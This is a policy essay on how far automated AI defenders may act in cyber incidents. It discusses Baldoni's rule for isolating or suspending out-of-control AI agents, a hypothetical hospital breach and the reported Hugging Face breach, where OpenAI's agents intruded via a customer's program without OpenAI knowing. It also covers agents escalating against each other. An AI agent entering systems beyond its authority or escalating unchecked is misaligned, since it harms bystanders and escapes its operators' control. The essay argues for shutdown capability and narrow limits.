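In *Fighting AI with AI* (2026), Roberto Baldoni, the first head of Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, bases a rule on that difference. He proposes that governments decide in advance when companies may take narrow, reversible measures on systems they control. For example, a company could isolate or suspend an out-of-control AI agent running on its computers, or cut off the agent's access. A defensive agent could block connections, cancel credentials, isolate machines or redirect traffic. Public authorities would decide on anything beyond those limits, and entering the systems of an adversary or a third country would require government authorization. Baldoni considers this consistent with the August 2026 memorandum, which requires written approval for each operation.

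A company rarely needs a government's permission to disconnect its own server. Advance approval matters more to a cloud provider, which controls machines that its customers depend on and may hesitate to shut them off. Suppose criminals use a stolen password to enter a hospital's records server, which a cloud provider hosts. They need 90 seconds to copy all the records, and the provider's staff need ten minutes to review an alert. The timings here are invented for illustration:

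| Time | Event | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The criminals begin copying records to a server abroad | None |
| 3 seconds | The provider's agent cancels the password and isolates the hospital's server | Approved in advance |
| 30 seconds | The agent alerts the hospital, the authorities and the company that hosts the foreign server | None needed |
| 10 minutes | Staff at the provider and the hospital decide whether to reconnect the server | The hospital's agreement |
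| 3 hours | The foreign hosting company suspends the criminals' server | Its contract with the customer |
| Next day, if the hosting company refuses | Officials decide whether anyone may enter the foreign server | Government authorization |

The criminals get about 3% of the records (3 seconds out of 90). If the agent had waited for a person, the criminals would have had all the records more than eight minutes before anyone approved a response. If the alarm was false, the hospital loses access to its records for ten minutes. That could be dangerous in an emergency room, so the hospital should be able to exempt certain servers or keep a second copy that staff can read.

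One drawback of the rule is that the criminals keep the stolen 3% of records for at least three hours. An agent allowed to enter the foreign server might have deleted those records within a minute. But the criminals could already have copied them elsewhere, and the server might belong to someone other than the criminals.

### Mistaken attribution

The Hugging Face breach is a good test of this rule because the attack's apparent source was not the real one. OpenAI's agents had relayed some of their activity through a customer's program on Modal, a cloud computing service. If Hugging Face had automatically struck back at the apparent source, it could have disabled the program of a customer who had done nothing wrong. OpenAI, itself a Hugging Face customer, did not know that its agents were responsible.

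Defenders can protect their own systems without knowing who is behind an attack. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and replaced at least two of the stolen credentials before either company knew who was responsible. Baldoni also points out that governments use false flags, and that investigators have to work out whether someone ordered an attack, lost control of an agent or had their agent hijacked. That can take days, which is a good reason to leave any action against the source to a slower process.

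Attackers could still exploit automatic blocking. For example, they could make an attack seem to come from a hospital's laboratory to trick the hospital's agent into cutting the laboratory off. An automatic block should therefore expire after a short time unless a person renews it.

### Shared cloud servers

Baldoni's rule is less clear when one company controls a machine and others rely on it. Modal could presumably have suspended the program that OpenAI's agents had taken over, without entering anyone else's network. But the customer who owned the program would have lost the use of it. A provider's control of a machine doesn't give it the customer's consent, although a contract can if it says plainly when the provider may act.

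The measure should also be as narrow as the technology allows. Suspending one customer's program is much easier to justify than shutting down a physical computer that 50 customers share. An action can cause harm even if the provider can undo it. If a clinic's appointment system goes down for an hour, restarting it doesn't bring back the patients who left. Governments that approve such measures in advance should limit how long they last and how many bystanders they may affect, and should require providers to tell affected customers immediately. As Baldoni acknowledges, governments will also need enough technical expertise to judge what companies tell them.

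### Two automated defenders

Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects autonomous AI systems to interact, and possibly compete, at machine speed with little human oversight. In a hypothetical case, a hospital's agent mistakes a burst of test results from its laboratory for an attack and blocks the laboratory. The laboratory's agent then mistakes the resulting hundreds of failed connections for an attack by the hospital and cancels the hospital's credentials. Doctors stop receiving results within seconds.

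If the hospital's and laboratory's agents can act only on their own systems, the damage stops once they cut the connection, because neither has anything left to react to. If each could enter the other's network, the hospital agent's first move would be a real intrusion, and the laboratory's agent would have good reason to respond more forcefully. Between two governments, the same sequence could start a serious conflict. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* warns that agents sent against real targets could cause escalation or interfere with their own country's other operations. It recommends that operators be able to shut agents down and keep records that nobody can alter.

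Redirecting traffic, one of the measures on Baldoni's list, is harmless if the defender sends the traffic to an empty machine of its own, but sending it through someone else's network could overload that network and trigger a third agent. Advance approval should therefore cover redirection only within the defender's own systems. Agents that automatically reconnect could also block each other repeatedly, so after two or three rounds they should leave the connection closed until someone at the hospital has called the laboratory.
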